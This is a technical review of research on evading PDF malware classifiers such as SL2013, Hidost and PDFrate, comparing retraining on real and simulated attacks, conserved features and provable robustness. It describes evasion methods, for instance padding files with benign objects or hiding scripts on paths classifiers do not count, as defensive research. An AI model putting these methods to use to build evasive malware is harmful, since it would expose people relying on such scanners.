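Before retraining, Hidost withstood EvadeML on only 2 of the 100 files, compared with 16 for SL2013, even though its developers had revised SL2013 partly to resist mimicry. The 95% confidence intervals, about 1% to 7% and 10% to 24%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Merging equivalent paths may stop an attacker from writing the same structure under different names but do little against EvadeML, which deletes and inserts whole objects. Hidost also uses 961 features instead of 6,087, so each feature may carry more weight and an attacker may need to change fewer of them.

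The binary version of PDFrate uses the same 135 features as the real-valued version but reduces each one to 0 or 1. Even without retraining, EvadeML failed to evade it with any of the 100 test files. The first attack therefore produced no evasive files to add to the training data, and the retraining loop ended with the original classifier.

The likely reason is that an attacker can no longer outweigh a few signs of malware by adding hundreds of pages and fonts, since extra copies don't change a binary feature. To remove a sign of malware, the attacker has to delete every instance of it, which may break the exploit.

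Changing the features a classifier uses can thus protect it against EvadeML as effectively as ten rounds of retraining, with much less effort. Neither result is evidence of protection against other attacks, some of which later defeated the retrained classifiers.

### A reported false positive rate of 85%

Chen and colleagues report a much worse result from retraining. They write that the developers of EvadeML tried it in follow-up work on the Contagio data, and that the false positive rate (FPR) rose to as much as 85%. The figure comes from Evans (2017), the slides for a June 2017 talk titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Chen and colleagues use it to argue for limiting the changes that a classifier has to withstand.

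Evans trained a random forest on Hidost's features and retrained it twice on evasive files. His slides give the false positive rate for two groups of benign files.

| Classifier | "Genome" files | Benign Contagio files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| After one round | 78% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 85% | 53% |

The slides don't define "genome", but Chen and colleagues use the word for the parts of benign PDFs that EvadeML inserts into malware. The 85% rate therefore probably applies to the documents those parts came from, while the rate for benign Contagio files is 53%. Either rate would make the classifier unusable.

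The gap between the two groups suggests that the retraining data caused the false alarms. EvadeML's files are labeled malicious in that data, but they contain large pieces of benign documents. If the data includes few benign files with the same pieces, the classifier learns to treat those pieces as signs of malware. It then flags the documents they came from and others that share their structure.

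In the 2016 slides, Evans compared retraining with and without additional benign files. Without them, the FPR was 77% and EvadeML still succeeded on 49% of its attempts. Adding them reduced the FPR to zero, but EvadeML then succeeded every time. Both retrained classifiers and the original had 99.83% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so that test did not reveal the false alarms. Evans titled the slide "(Probably) Doesn't Work" and noted that more experiments were in progress.

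*Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017), slides from a talk in February, describes a later, more successful attempt at retraining, which used the evasive files together with all the benign files available to the attacker. EvadeML then succeeded only 11% of the time, an evasion robustness of 89%, which is fairly close to what Tong and colleagues achieved. The FPR was 7%, still far too high for ordinary use but much lower than the 85% that Chen and colleagues cite.

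### Why the two experiments disagree

Nobody has run both procedures on the same classifier and files, so the causes of the disagreement are uncertain. The type of classifier may be one, since Evans retrained a random forest, while SL2013 is a support vector machine. The two form their decision boundaries differently, so the same examples that look mislabeled could affect them differently.

Evans may also have added many more evasive files to the training set than Tong and colleagues did. In 2016, he kept 250 of the 500 seeds out of training, which left up to 250 for the retraining loop, while Tong and colleagues used 40. A classifier trained on more evasive files built from benign parts is more likely to treat those parts as malicious.

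The two studies also reported different measures, FPR and AUC. An FPR depends on the threshold at which a classifier calls a file malicious, but AUC depends only on how it ranks files. If retraining raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, yet many benign files could cross the old threshold. Tong and colleagues measured evasion robustness at a fixed threshold and accuracy on ordinary files across all thresholds. Nothing in their results suggests an FPR near 85%, but an operator can't tell from the AUC alone how many benign files SL2013 would flag at the threshold that stopped EvadeML 96% of the time.

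Chen and colleagues present Evans's experiment as a case of adversarially robust training, which they define as training against the worst changes within a fixed distance of the original file. EvadeML has no such limit and can keep editing as long as the file still works in the sandbox and the search has generations left. An evasive file may end up very close to real benign documents, and labeling it malicious then risks false alarms on those documents. The 85% is therefore poor evidence about retraining with tightly limited changes.

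Tong and colleagues also used EvadeML, so its lack of a distance limit does not by itself explain their better results. Their search stopped after 20 generations per file. Evans's charts extend to 800 and 2,000 generations, but it is unclear from the slides whether these are totals for all the files. If some of his searches ran for more than 20 generations, the resulting evasive files may differ more from the originals. His figures also predate the published correction of EvadeML's feature extraction, and it is unclear whether the bug affected them.

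### The cost of running a sandbox in the loop

Retraining SL2013 took about six days. Tong and colleagues divided the 40 seeds between two servers, each with an 18-core processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Most of the difficulty comes from the sandbox, which needs a lot of memory and processing power to run many virtual machines at once.

With 20 generations of 48 variants, EvadeML can test up to 960 variants per seed, or 38,400 for all 40 seeds. It stops early on a seed once it finds an evasive file, so the first rounds are relatively quick. Later rounds take longer because the improved classifier is harder to evade. The last round takes the longest because EvadeML finds no evasive files and has to run all 20 generations on every seed. Tong and colleagues also measured robustness on the 100 test files after every round, which can require up to 96,000 more variants each time.

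Attacking the original classifier takes much less time. Evans reported in 2016 that EvadeML needed about 46 hours on a typical desktop computer to find versions of all 500 files that evaded SL2013. A defender who retrains on real files must also repeat much of the work when the features change or a new attack appears. Feature-space retraining avoids most of this work because it does not use the sandbox.

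## Retraining on simulated changes, with and without conserved features

Feature-space retraining changes only a file's feature values and needs no sandbox, so it can run for many more rounds than the EvadeML experiments. In *How Robust is Robust ML?*, another version of their study of realizable attacks, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) ran a feature-space experiment on SL2013 for 220 rounds, adding 4,461 simulated examples to the training data. Retraining on real files for that many rounds would take more than four months.

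Simulated attacks are also mathematically convenient. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) presented the version of the retraining loop that Tong and colleagues later adapted. An earlier method solved the defender's side of the game directly but could handle only 10 to 30 features. Retraining did nearly as well as that method on a spam-filtering task with 30 features, and it also worked with 2,000.

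Li and colleagues proved that if the loop ends because the attack finds nothing new, the total loss on the final training data is at least as large as the lowest loss the defender could achieve in the game. The training data include the original and every altered version the loop found of each malicious file, whereas the game counts each file once, in the form the attacker would give it. Since no loss is negative, the extra examples can only raise the total. By making this total small, the defender also limits the loss in the game. The guarantee covers only the training files, and only an attacker who does no better than the simulated one.

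Two of the PDF classifiers withstood simulated attacks but not real ones. This contradicts the argument that a classifier that withstands simulated attacks should also withstand real ones because simulated attackers are stronger. Support for that argument comes from Li and colleagues, who used data from an experiment in which people tried to get spam and phishing emails past a filter. The people did much worse than the automated attack.

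### The objective and the search

The simulated attacker of Tong and colleagues looks for the feature vector x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Q(x) = f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

Here x_M is the feature vector of the original malicious file, and x is the altered version. The function f gives the classifier's score, which is positive for a malicious verdict and negative for a benign one. The function c measures how far x is from x_M. For binary features, this is the number of features changed (the L0 distance). The constant λ weights this distance against the score. The attacker therefore tries to lower the score as far as possible, even past the decision boundary, but makes a change only if it lowers the score by more than λ.

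With thousands of features, the attacker can't try every combination. Li and colleagues proposed a search called Coordinate Greedy, which picks one feature at random, tries its possible values and keeps the value that gives the lowest Q. It repeats this until further changes barely lower Q.

Suppose an invented classifier reads four structural paths: /Root/OpenAction/JS, /Root/Metadata, /Root/Outlines (bookmarks) and /Root/PageLabels (page numbering). The malicious file contains only the first, so x_M is 1000. The classifier finds bookmarks or page labels alone slightly suspicious, but treats the two together as a strong sign of a benign file. With λ at 0.05, the relevant vectors have these values:

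| Vector | Score f(x) | Features changed | Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 (original) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1010 or 1001 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0000 | −0.30 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0100 | −0.33 | 2 | −0.23 |
| 0010 or 0001 | −0.20 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 1011 | −0.20 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 0011 | −1.00 | 3 | −0.85 |
| 0111 | −1.03 | 4 | −0.83 |

A search that starts from 1000 might first try adding bookmarks. That would raise Q from 0.50 to 0.65, so the search rejects the change. Removing the JavaScript path lowers Q to −0.25, so the search keeps that change. From 0000, adding any one of the other three paths raises Q, so the search stops. The classifier labels this vector benign, but the search has missed a vector with a lower Q that requires adding two paths at once.

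Random restarts reduce this problem. A second search might start from 1011, which already has both additions. Removing the JavaScript path then lowers Q from −0.10 to −0.85, and no other single change improves on that. The attacker keeps the best result from all the searches, here 0011. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the chance of missing the best solution fell quickly as they added restarts. If even the best vector scored as malicious, the attack would have failed, and the loop would add nothing for that file.

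A smaller λ simulates an attacker who is willing to alter more of the file. In the example, adding metadata lowers the score by only 0.03, which is less than the penalty when λ is 0.05, so the attacker doesn't add it. When λ is 0.005, the attacker does add it and ends up at 0111, with all four features changed.

But the winning vector no longer has the JavaScript path that contained this file's exploit. It describes a harmless document with bookmarks and page labels, and the retraining loop would add it to the training data as a malicious example.

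### Results against EvadeML

Tong and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers with EvadeML on the same 100 malicious files as before. The table compares their evasion robustness with that of the classifiers retrained on real files.

| Classifier | Before retraining | Retrained on real files | Retrained on simulated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% |
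| PDFrate, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFrate, binary version | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

An earlier version of the study gives 60% for SL2013, which is practically the same result on 100 files. For both SL2013 and Hidost, retraining on simulated changes provided much of the protection that real files did, but EvadeML still evaded the classifiers on about a third of the files. The gap between simulated and real retraining is far too large to be chance. Berger, Dvir and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the same objective to retrain Android malware detectors, and simulated retraining sometimes left a detector easier to evade than before (*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, 2022).

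The likely reason is that many of the simulated examples resemble 0011. A classifier trained on them learns from vectors that no working malicious file would have, and may learn too little about files that keep their exploit and hide it among benign objects. The simulated attacker has more freedom than EvadeML, but training against a stronger attacker helps only if its examples resemble real attack files.

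Real-valued PDFrate is the exception because retraining on simulated changes worked at least as well as retraining on real files. The four-file difference between 96% and 100% could easily be due to chance. For binary PDFrate, the simulation found evasive vectors although EvadeML had found no evasive files, so retraining ran for several rounds to fix a weakness that EvadeML could not exploit.

Retraining on simulated changes made both versions of PDFrate worse at detecting ordinary malware at low false positive rates (FPRs). The real-valued version lost more. Its area under the curve (AUC) fell to slightly below 99%, while the version retrained on real files stayed above 99.99%. Tong and colleagues report that the loss was worst at FPRs below 1.5%, although they gave the figure as 15% in an earlier version of the paper. Hidost lost detection mainly at FPRs below 1%, and SL2013 lost a little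 at low FPRs.

A high AUC can hide such a loss. A classifier that caught no malware at FPRs below 1%, where operators need to work, and all of it above that would still have an AUC of 99%. PDFrate's perfect result against EvadeML may be partly due to a general shift toward malicious verdicts, which would not show up in the AUC.

### What the price of a change can express

Tong and colleagues tried λ at both 0.05 and 0.005 on SL2013, then used 0.005 for the other classifiers. If λ is too large, the simulated attacker avoids changes that a real attacker could easily make, such as adding pages, but if it is too small, the attacker may remove whatever made the file malicious. Li and colleagues illustrated the effect of a small λ with images of handwritten digits. As they lowered λ, attacks on their neural networks produced images that no longer looked anything like the original digit.

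A single penalty for all feature changes also does not distinguish harmless additions from risky deletions. Tong and colleagues therefore set the penalty at 0.5 for changing a feature at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones, and at 0.05 for changing any other feature. After retraining with these penalties, SL2013 withstood EvadeML on only 10% of the test files, no better than without retraining.

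The experiment doesn't show whether the idea or the choice of penalties was at fault. Even the lower penalties on changes were ten times as high as in the runs with λ at 0.005, so the simulated attacker may have made too few changes. The idea may also be at fault, because how often a feature occurs in malware is a poor guide to whether the malware needs it.

### Finding the features that the exploit needs

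Conserved features are features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. In the slides for their 2019 talk, Tong and colleagues describe two kinds of conserved structural path: paths to objects that contain malicious code, and paths the PDF needs to work. The idea applies only to binary features, because it is unclear what conserving a number, such as a page count of 12, would mean.

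To find them, Tong and colleagues ran an automated procedure on the 40 malicious files used as retraining seeds. For each file, it worked as follows:

1. Delete one object from the document tree, rebuild the PDF and open it in the Cuckoo sandbox. If the malicious behavior still appears, the object's path is not conserved. If it disappears, the path is a candidate. Where several objects share a path, the software deletes them all together.
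2. Replace the object at each candidate path with one from a benign PDF, and run the sandbox again. If the malicious behavior survives, drop the path from the candidates. The paths that remain are the file's conserved features.

The replacement step matters because EvadeML can swap objects as well as delete them. A document might stop working if an object is deleted but still work if the object is replaced with a benign one.

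Paths also depend on one another. Deleting /Root/OpenAction removes /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/OpenAction/S as well, since both lie below it. The procedure records these dependent paths so that later steps can treat them together.

The 40 files do not all need the same paths, so the last step combines their lists into one. It drops a path, along with its dependents, if the files in which the path is not conserved outnumber those in which it is by at least three to one. A path therefore stays if it is conserved in at least 11 of the 40 files. Tong and colleagues favored keeping paths because losing a necessary one would let the simulated attacker remove the exploit again. The combined list may include paths that a particular file doesn't need and omit some that it does.

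For SL2013, the procedure kept 8 of 6,087 paths. Four are /Root/Names and three paths below it that lead to JavaScript. Three are /Root/OpenAction and its entries /JS and /S. The eighth is /Root/Pages, which benign PDFs also contain, so a conserved feature need not be a sign of malware and may just be something the document needs.

Hidost's list has 7 paths, the same ones as SL2013's except /Root/OpenAction. Tong and colleagues obtained it by applying Hidost's rules for merging paths to the results for SL2013. For binary PDFrate, they deleted each conserved path from a seed file and noted which of PDFrate's features changed from 1 to 0. The combined list has four features: two mark JavaScript, one marks pages and one concerns page dimensions.

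This procedure runs the sandbox after every deletion and replacement, but only before retraining begins, so the retraining loop can run for hundreds of rounds without it. The list of conserved features is only as reliable as the sandbox. If the malware fails to run for an unrelated reason, an unnecessary path looks conserved. The seeds also exploit only a few old flaws, so other malware might need other paths. Finally, an attacker may be able to hide a feature from the classifier even when the exploit needs it, as happened in a later attack on PDFrate.

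### Why statistical selection misses them

L1 regularization is a standard way to reduce thousands of features to a few important ones. It penalizes a classifier for the total size of its feature weights, so that training sets most weights to zero. Tong and colleagues increased the penalty until the number of remaining features matched the number of conserved ones, then compared the two lists. They also reduced the penalty until the remaining features included every conserved one.

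| Classifier | All features | Conserved features | Conserved features in a selection of the same size | Selection size needed to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFrate, binary version | 135 | 4 | 1 | 83 |

For binary PDFrate, the selection had to include more than 60% of all the features before it covered the four conserved ones.

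The method favors features that separate the malicious training files from the benign ones, whatever the reason. Missing metadata may separate them very well, although the exploit does not depend on it. The malware cannot work without /Root/Pages, but that feature barely separates the two groups. Unmodified files don't show whether the malware needs a feature. To find out, someone has to remove the feature and check whether the malware still works.

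A support vector machine using the eight statistically selected features for SL2013 had an AUC above 99% on ordinary files, but EvadeML evaded it easily. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on all 100 test files, but its AUC on ordinary files was just under 95%, and it did especially badly at low false positive rates.

The perfect robustness was almost guaranteed, because Tong and colleagues had selected the features that survive EvadeML's deletions and replacements. The test does show that features selected using 40 files also worked on 100 others, though all the files came from the same narrow pool.

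Most of the eight conserved paths concern JavaScript, but a simpler rule that calls a PDF malicious if it contains JavaScript has a somewhat lower AUC than the eight-path classifier. Tong and colleagues found that this rule flags about 4% of benign files and misses about 14% of malicious ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 91%. Neither classifier would be usable alone. The JavaScript rule would raise about 40 false alarms per 1,000 benign PDFs, and an attacker whose exploit doesn't need JavaScript could evade it.

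### Retraining with conserved features held fixed

A classifier can keep all its features and still benefit from knowing which ones are conserved. Tong and colleagues left the objective Q(x) unchanged but added a constraint:

x_i = x_M,i for every feature i in S

where S is the set of conserved features. The simulated attacker can neither remove nor add these features but may change any others.

In the four-path example, suppose S contains only the JavaScript path. The attacker can no longer reach 0011, and the best remaining vector is 1011, which the classifier still labels benign with a score of −0.20. Retraining adds this vector to the training data as malicious. It represents a JavaScript exploit in a document with bookmarks and page labels, which a real attacker could well produce, whereas 0011 represents a file with no exploit left.

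With the automatically identified features held fixed, robustness against EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost, while binary PDFrate stayed at 100%. On ordinary files, Hidost regained detection at FPRs below 1%, and the AUC of binary PDFrate rose from about 99.9% to more than 99.99%, with the clearest gains at low FPRs. The two procedures differed only in which changes the simulated attacker could make, so these results support the view that impossible training examples had caused much of the damage.

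SL2013 remained a little short of the 96% it reached with real files, possibly because the combined list does not suit every file, so the simulated attacker could still disable some exploits. To compensate, Tong and colleagues added about 4,500 vectors after the loop ended, each made by copying all the features of a malicious file into a benign one, which leaves the exploit intact. Robustness rose by seven files out of 100, to 94%, though part of that gain could be luck.

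### Choosing the set by hand

The automated procedure requires a sandbox, working malware and software that can take documents apart and rebuild them. A specialist in PDF exploits could instead list the features that seem essential. Tong and colleagues tested the most obvious choice, holding only JavaScript fixed. The table shows evasion robustness against EvadeML.

| Features held fixed during simulated retraining | SL2013 | Hidost |
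|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 70% |
| Automatically identified set | 87% | 100% |
| JavaScript only | 100% | 53% |

On SL2013, retraining with the simple choice of conserved features worked better than with the automated choice, and at least as well as retraining on real files. On Hidost, it worked worse than retraining with no features held fixed. With 100 test files, the sample of files alone probably doesn't explain either difference. But each figure appears to describe a single retrained classifier, and both the simulated search and EvadeML involve chance, so repeated runs would show how much of the contrast between SL2013 and Hidost is stable.

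If this difference between the classifiers is stable, it is a reason not to choose the set of conserved features by hand. SL2013 and Hidost process PDFs in nearly the same way, and the exploits in the test files depend on the same things whichever classifier examines them. A specialist could not have predicted from knowledge of PDFs that JavaScript would be enough for one classifier and harmful for the other, and would have had to retrain both and attack them with real files.

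The automated set was the safer choice in these experiments because it improved both classifiers, but a shorter list did better on SL2013. The procedure identifies which paths the malware needs, but a path's value in retraining also depends on how the classifier uses it and which other changes the simulated attacker can still make. A developer could start with the automated list, add or remove features, and keep the version that does best against EvadeML on files outside the training data. Each comparison would require another full run of EvadeML and its sandbox. The developer would also need a separate set of files for the final test, because picking the best of several versions inflates its score.

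## Testing retrained classifiers with attacks absent from training

Real-attack retraining did well against EvadeML, but EvadeML had also supplied the training files. A high score could therefore mean that the classifier has become harder to evade in general, or only that it has learned to recognize patterns specific to EvadeML's files. A transfer test separates these explanations by using an attack absent from training. Vaccination had already failed such a test when mimicry evaded classifiers trained on random-value disguises.

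Tong and colleagues ran transfer tests on SL2013, Hidost and both versions of PDFrate. They compared classifiers retrained on EvadeML files with classifiers retrained on simulated changes, and they regard a defense as general if it withstands all or most of the other attacks. EvadeML never evaded binary PDFrate, so the "EvadeML-retrained" version of that classifier is the original one.

### Mimicry and Mimicry+

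The two mimicry attacks work only against PDFrate. Tong and colleagues started from the same 100 malicious test files as in their EvadeML experiments. For each file, the standard attack makes 30 imitations, picks the most benign-looking one, and opens only that one in the sandbox. If it no longer works, the attack fails, even if another imitation would have worked and evaded the classifier.

Mimicry+ first opens all 30 versions in the sandbox, then chooses among those that still work. It also imitates the 30 PDFs that the target classifier scores as most benign, instead of 30 chosen at random. Both changes improve the attacker's choices but add no new way to edit a file.

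The standard attack did little damage to the classifiers retrained on EvadeML files. Mimicry+ did much more, according to the evasion robustness figures in the slides by Tong and colleagues:

| Classifier | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on simulated changes | Simulated changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, real-valued | 6% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFrate, binary version | 84% (original classifier) | 100% | 100% |

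After retraining, real-valued PDFrate withstood EvadeML on 96% of the files. A tester who tried only the standard mimicry attack would have concluded that this protection carried over to other attacks.

The drop likely occurs because the two attacks change PDFrate's features in different ways. EvadeML inserts and deletes whole objects, so many counts change together, while Mimicry can set many features separately. The resulting combinations of values probably never occurred in EvadeML's files. The simulated attacker also changes one feature at a time, so its examples are more likely to include these combinations.

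Simulated retraining also fixed a weakness in binary PDFrate that real files can exploit, even though EvadeML could not exploit it. Mimicry+ evaded the original classifier with 16 of 100 files and the retrained versions with none. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of files detected, about 76% to 90% for the original and 96% to 100% for the retrained versions, do not overlap.

### MalGAN

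MalGAN requires binary features, so Tong and colleagues ran it on SL2013, Hidost and binary PDFrate. The classifiers retrained on EvadeML files had 0% evasion robustness in most cases. Those retrained with conserved features held fixed withstood the attack on every file.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because MalGAN closely resembles the simulated attack used in retraining. MalGAN only adds features, so every path that the exploit needs remains in the feature vector. The simulated attack must also keep those paths and can add nearly any other feature. It could have produced almost every vector that MalGAN can, so MalGAN mainly tests how thoroughly the simulated attack searched the vectors available to it. EvadeML's additions, in contrast, came from a few benign documents, and a classifier trained on them may have seen few of the other paths that make a file look benign.

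MalGAN also produced no PDFs, and turning its output into working files may be harder than Tong and colleagues assume, because some paths require others. A document can't contain /Root/Outlines/First, the first bookmark, without /Root/Outlines, and MalGAN has no rule that makes it add both. An attacker building the file would have to add the missing parent path, which could change the classification. The 0% result therefore shows a serious weakness in how the classifiers handle feature vectors, but doesn't measure how many working files would evade them.

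### Reverse mimicry

Reverse mimicry provides firmer evidence because the attack files are real. The 376 files that passed the sandbox check are benign documents with malicious JavaScript inserted. Their creators made them years earlier, without reference to these classifiers, so the test replays existing files rather than searching for weaknesses. The table shows the share each classifier detected.

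| Classifier | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on simulated changes | Simulated, conserved features fixed | Simulated, only JavaScript fixed | Conserved features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 25% | 69% | 89% | 77% | 84% |
| Hidost | 28% | 47% | 97% | 93% | 79% |
| PDFrate, real-valued | 32% | 100% | – | – | – |
| PDFrate, binary version | 97% (original classifier) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

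Three classifiers that had withstood EvadeML on at least 96% of test files detected no more than a third of the files from an attack absent from their training. Tong and colleagues give no scores for the three before retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining on EvadeML's files helped slightly, made no difference or did harm.

The SL2013 results also show the danger of using a single attack to choose among defenses. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed had worked better against EvadeML than holding the automatically identified set fixed, but it detected 77% of the reverse mimicry files, compared with 89% for the identified set. A developer who chose between them using EvadeML alone would have picked the version that missed about twice as many of these files. On Hidost, the JavaScript-only version had done poorly against EvadeML but detected 93% of the reverse mimicry files.

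The last column gives results for classifiers that use only the conserved features. SL2013's missed 16% of the malicious files and Hidost's missed 21%, even though the malware needs those features. Tong and colleagues explain that the malicious scripts sit on paths too rare for these systems to count, so the scripts still run but no feature records them. They suggest that this may make classifiers based on structure inherently difficult to harden.

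Retraining with conserved features nevertheless did better than using those features alone, by 18 percentage points on Hidost, or about 68 files. Tong and colleagues consider this remarkable because it means a classifier can remain robust when an attack gets around the conserved features.

Some of those detections may have a less favorable explanation. If a script sits on an uncounted path and inserting it changes no counted path, the infected file has exactly the same features as the benign document it came from, so the classifier must give both the same verdict. A retrained Hidost can catch such a file only by also raising a false alarm on the original document. If the insertion did change the structure elsewhere, the classifier could have genuinely detected the file through its other 954 features. Running the classifier on the benign documents before the insertion would show which explanation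 is correct, but Tong and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The tests also used only one of the three kinds of reverse mimicry, inserted scripts, and left out embedded executables and embedded PDFs. Maiorca and colleagues found that success against one kind is a poor guide to success against the others. PJScan, which looks for malicious JavaScript, did very well against inserted scripts, while Slayer NEO did well against embedded PDFs because it extracts and analyzes them. No system they examined reliably caught all three kinds. Most of the conserved features found for SL2013 and Hidost concern JavaScript, so these classifiers may do better against inserted scripts than they would against the other two kinds.

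### Later tests of the conserved-feature classifier

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) independently tested the classifier that Tong and colleagues had released, without retraining it. The classifier is a support vector machine trained on structural paths with conserved features held fixed. The study built new reverse mimicry files from 500 starting files and confirmed in Cuckoo that the new files worked. The classifier detected more than half of them, which agrees with the earlier finding that it has some protection against this attack but doesn't confirm a rate near 90%.

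The same researchers also ran two feature-space attacks that switch individual paths on or off. One follows the classifier's gradient, which requires access to the model. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates over several generations and needs only the classifier's scores. When the attacks were limited to 1,000 steps or queries, the classifier kept the correct verdict on 94% of files under the gradient attack and 71% under the genetic one.

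Oddly, the attacker with more information did worse. Following gradients may be a poor way to search, because they describe the effect of very small changes and a path is either present or absent. An attacker with full access could also run the genetic attack, so 71% is the more relevant figure for that attacker. However, *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* does not describe any restriction that kept the conserved features in place. Some of the 29% that evaded the classifier may therefore represent files whose exploit no longer works, as with many of the examples in ordinary simulated retraining.

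The paper's own detector is another possible way to deal with scripts on uncounted paths. It represents each object by the names and types of its entries and links objects in a graph by their references, so an inserted script appears in the graph wherever it is in the document. The best version detected all the reverse mimicry files without training on evasive examples. However, detection fell to 42% when the researchers trained its language model on 20,000 PDFs instead of 65,000, so the richer description alone does not guarantee robustness.

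### Whether simulated attacks generalize better

Tong and colleagues conclude that retraining on simulated changes, with conserved features held fixed, protects against a variety of real attacks, whereas retraining on a single real attack can fail badly when the attacker uses another. The second claim has good support, since Mimicry+ and reverse mimicry, which both used working files, defeated classifiers that had done well against EvadeML.

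For classifiers that use structural paths, retraining on simulated attacks did not generalize especially well unless the simulation held conserved features fixed. Hidost caught only 47% of the reverse mimicry files without this constraint and 97% with it. Most of its protection against this attack thus depended on information about real exploits that Tong and colleagues had obtained with a sandbox.

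The two kinds of retraining also differed in the amount and variety of data they added, not just in whether the attacks were real or simulated. All the EvadeML training files came from 40 malicious PDFs and a small set of benign ones. Ten rounds could add at most 400 files to SL2013's training data, while a 220-round run of simulated retraining on the same classifier added 4,461 examples. A classifier might generalize better simply because it was trained on more examples, with more varied additions. To separate these effects, researchers could run EvadeML with many more malicious files and different benign PDFs, or limit simulated retraining to 400 examples.

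The transfer attacks also favor the conserved-feature defense. MalGAN only adds features, Mimicry mostly adds or increases them, and reverse mimicry adds a payload to a benign document. These attacks rarely remove the features that the simulated attacker was not allowed to change. EvadeML can delete and replace objects, and among the study's attacks that produced real files, it remained the hardest test for SL2013 retrained with conserved features. A stronger test of generalization would use another attack that deletes and replaces objects, preferably with malware from outside the Contagio collection.

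Some of the advantage may also come from a greater tendency to label files malicious. Simulated retraining gave real-valued PDFrate its perfect scores but also lowered its detection rate at low false positive rates. The released conserved-feature classifier falsely flagged 4.96% of benign Contagio documents in the 2025 tests. A classifier that flags more files will usually score better against every attack, and a generally robust classifier would show the same pattern in these tables. A fairer comparison would set each classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate before running the attacks.

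The results also don't show that real attacks make poor training material in general. Tong and colleagues retrained on one real attack at a time and did not combine EvadeML, Mimicry+ and reverse mimicry files in one training set. Berger and colleagues, who tested only Android malware detectors, found that retraining on one real attack sometimes protected against others. A defender who combined several real attacks would still need to keep at least one out of training, because otherwise the final test would again measure how well the classifier detects attacks it was trained on.

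## Proving that insertions and deletions cannot change the verdict

Every test so far shows how a classifier handled the attacks run against it. Retraining on EvadeML's files seemed to work until other attacks defeated the same classifiers, and nobody can test every possible future attack. Chen and colleagues instead define a set of changes to a malicious PDF and use software to prove that no change in the set makes a neural network classify the file as benign. They also train the network so that the proof succeeds for as many files as possible.

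Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of malicious test files for which such a robustness property can be proved. A proof covers every attack that stays within the chosen set of changes, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks by someone who knows how the network works. It gives no protection against changes outside that set.

### Measuring distance in branches

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues show a malicious PDF that Gmail's scanner accepted as benign once it contained 12,188 extra objects under /Root/Pages. The exploit still worked. Adding these objects takes an attacker almost no effort, so a useful robustness property has to cover edits of this size.

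A limit on the number of changed features would be a poor way to bound insertions and deletions. Changes under /Root/Metadata can flip at most 4 of the structural path features, while changes under /Root/Pages can flip up to 1,195. A limit of 4 would exclude most page insertions. A limit of 1,195 would allow them, but it would also let the attacker rewrite many of the smaller branches at the same time.

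Chen and colleagues therefore introduced the subtree distance, which is the number of branches directly under the root that differ between two PDFs, regardless of how much each branch differs. Suppose a malicious file has the top-level branches /Type, /Pages and /OpenAction. Inserting one page or a thousand changes only /Pages, so the distance between the old and new files is one. If the attacker also adds a /Metadata branch, the distance becomes two.

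Their formal definition counts the top-level subtrees found in either file, excluding those that are identical in both. Read literally, this would count an altered subtree twice, once in its old form and once in its new one. In their examples it counts only once, so the definition fits the examples only if subtrees are matched by name.

### Five properties and their intervals

The files in this study have 42 possible top-level branches. Chen and colleagues defined five properties, each requiring that no change of a certain kind can turn a malicious verdict benign.

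| Property | Changes the attacker may make | Subtree distance | Intervals for the test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delete anything within any one branch | 1 | 15,672 |
| B | Insert anything within any one branch | 1 | 143,472 |
| C | Delete anything within any two branches | 2 | 33,711 |
| D | Insert anything within all branches but one | 41 | 143,472 |
| E | Insert anything anywhere | 42 | 3,416 |

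A deletion can remove all or part of a branch, and an insertion can add a new branch or extend an existing one.

The proof needs each property in a form that a neural network can process. The features of each branch sit next to one another in the feature vector, so a change to one branch affects a single block of features. The software replaces the value 0 or 1 with the interval [0, 1] for every feature that the attacker could change, and leaves the other features as they are.

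In an invented example, a classifier checks for six paths in three branches. The malicious file contains /Root/OpenAction, /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/Pages, but not /Root/Pages/Kids, /Root/Metadata or /Root/Metadata/Length.

| Change | OpenAction | OpenAction/JS | Pages | Pages/Kids | Metadata | Metadata/Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original file) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion in OpenAction | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
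| Insertion in Pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion in Metadata | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Insertion anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Insertion can only turn a 0 into a 1, so features that are already 1 stay fixed. Deletion can only do the reverse, so features that are already 0 stay fixed. Each row represents every combination of values within its intervals.

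Deletion is slightly more complicated in a real document, because several branches may refer to the same object. Chen and colleagues use a parser to work out what each deletion removes. An object disappears only if nothing else refers to it. Otherwise, its other paths remain in the feature vector.

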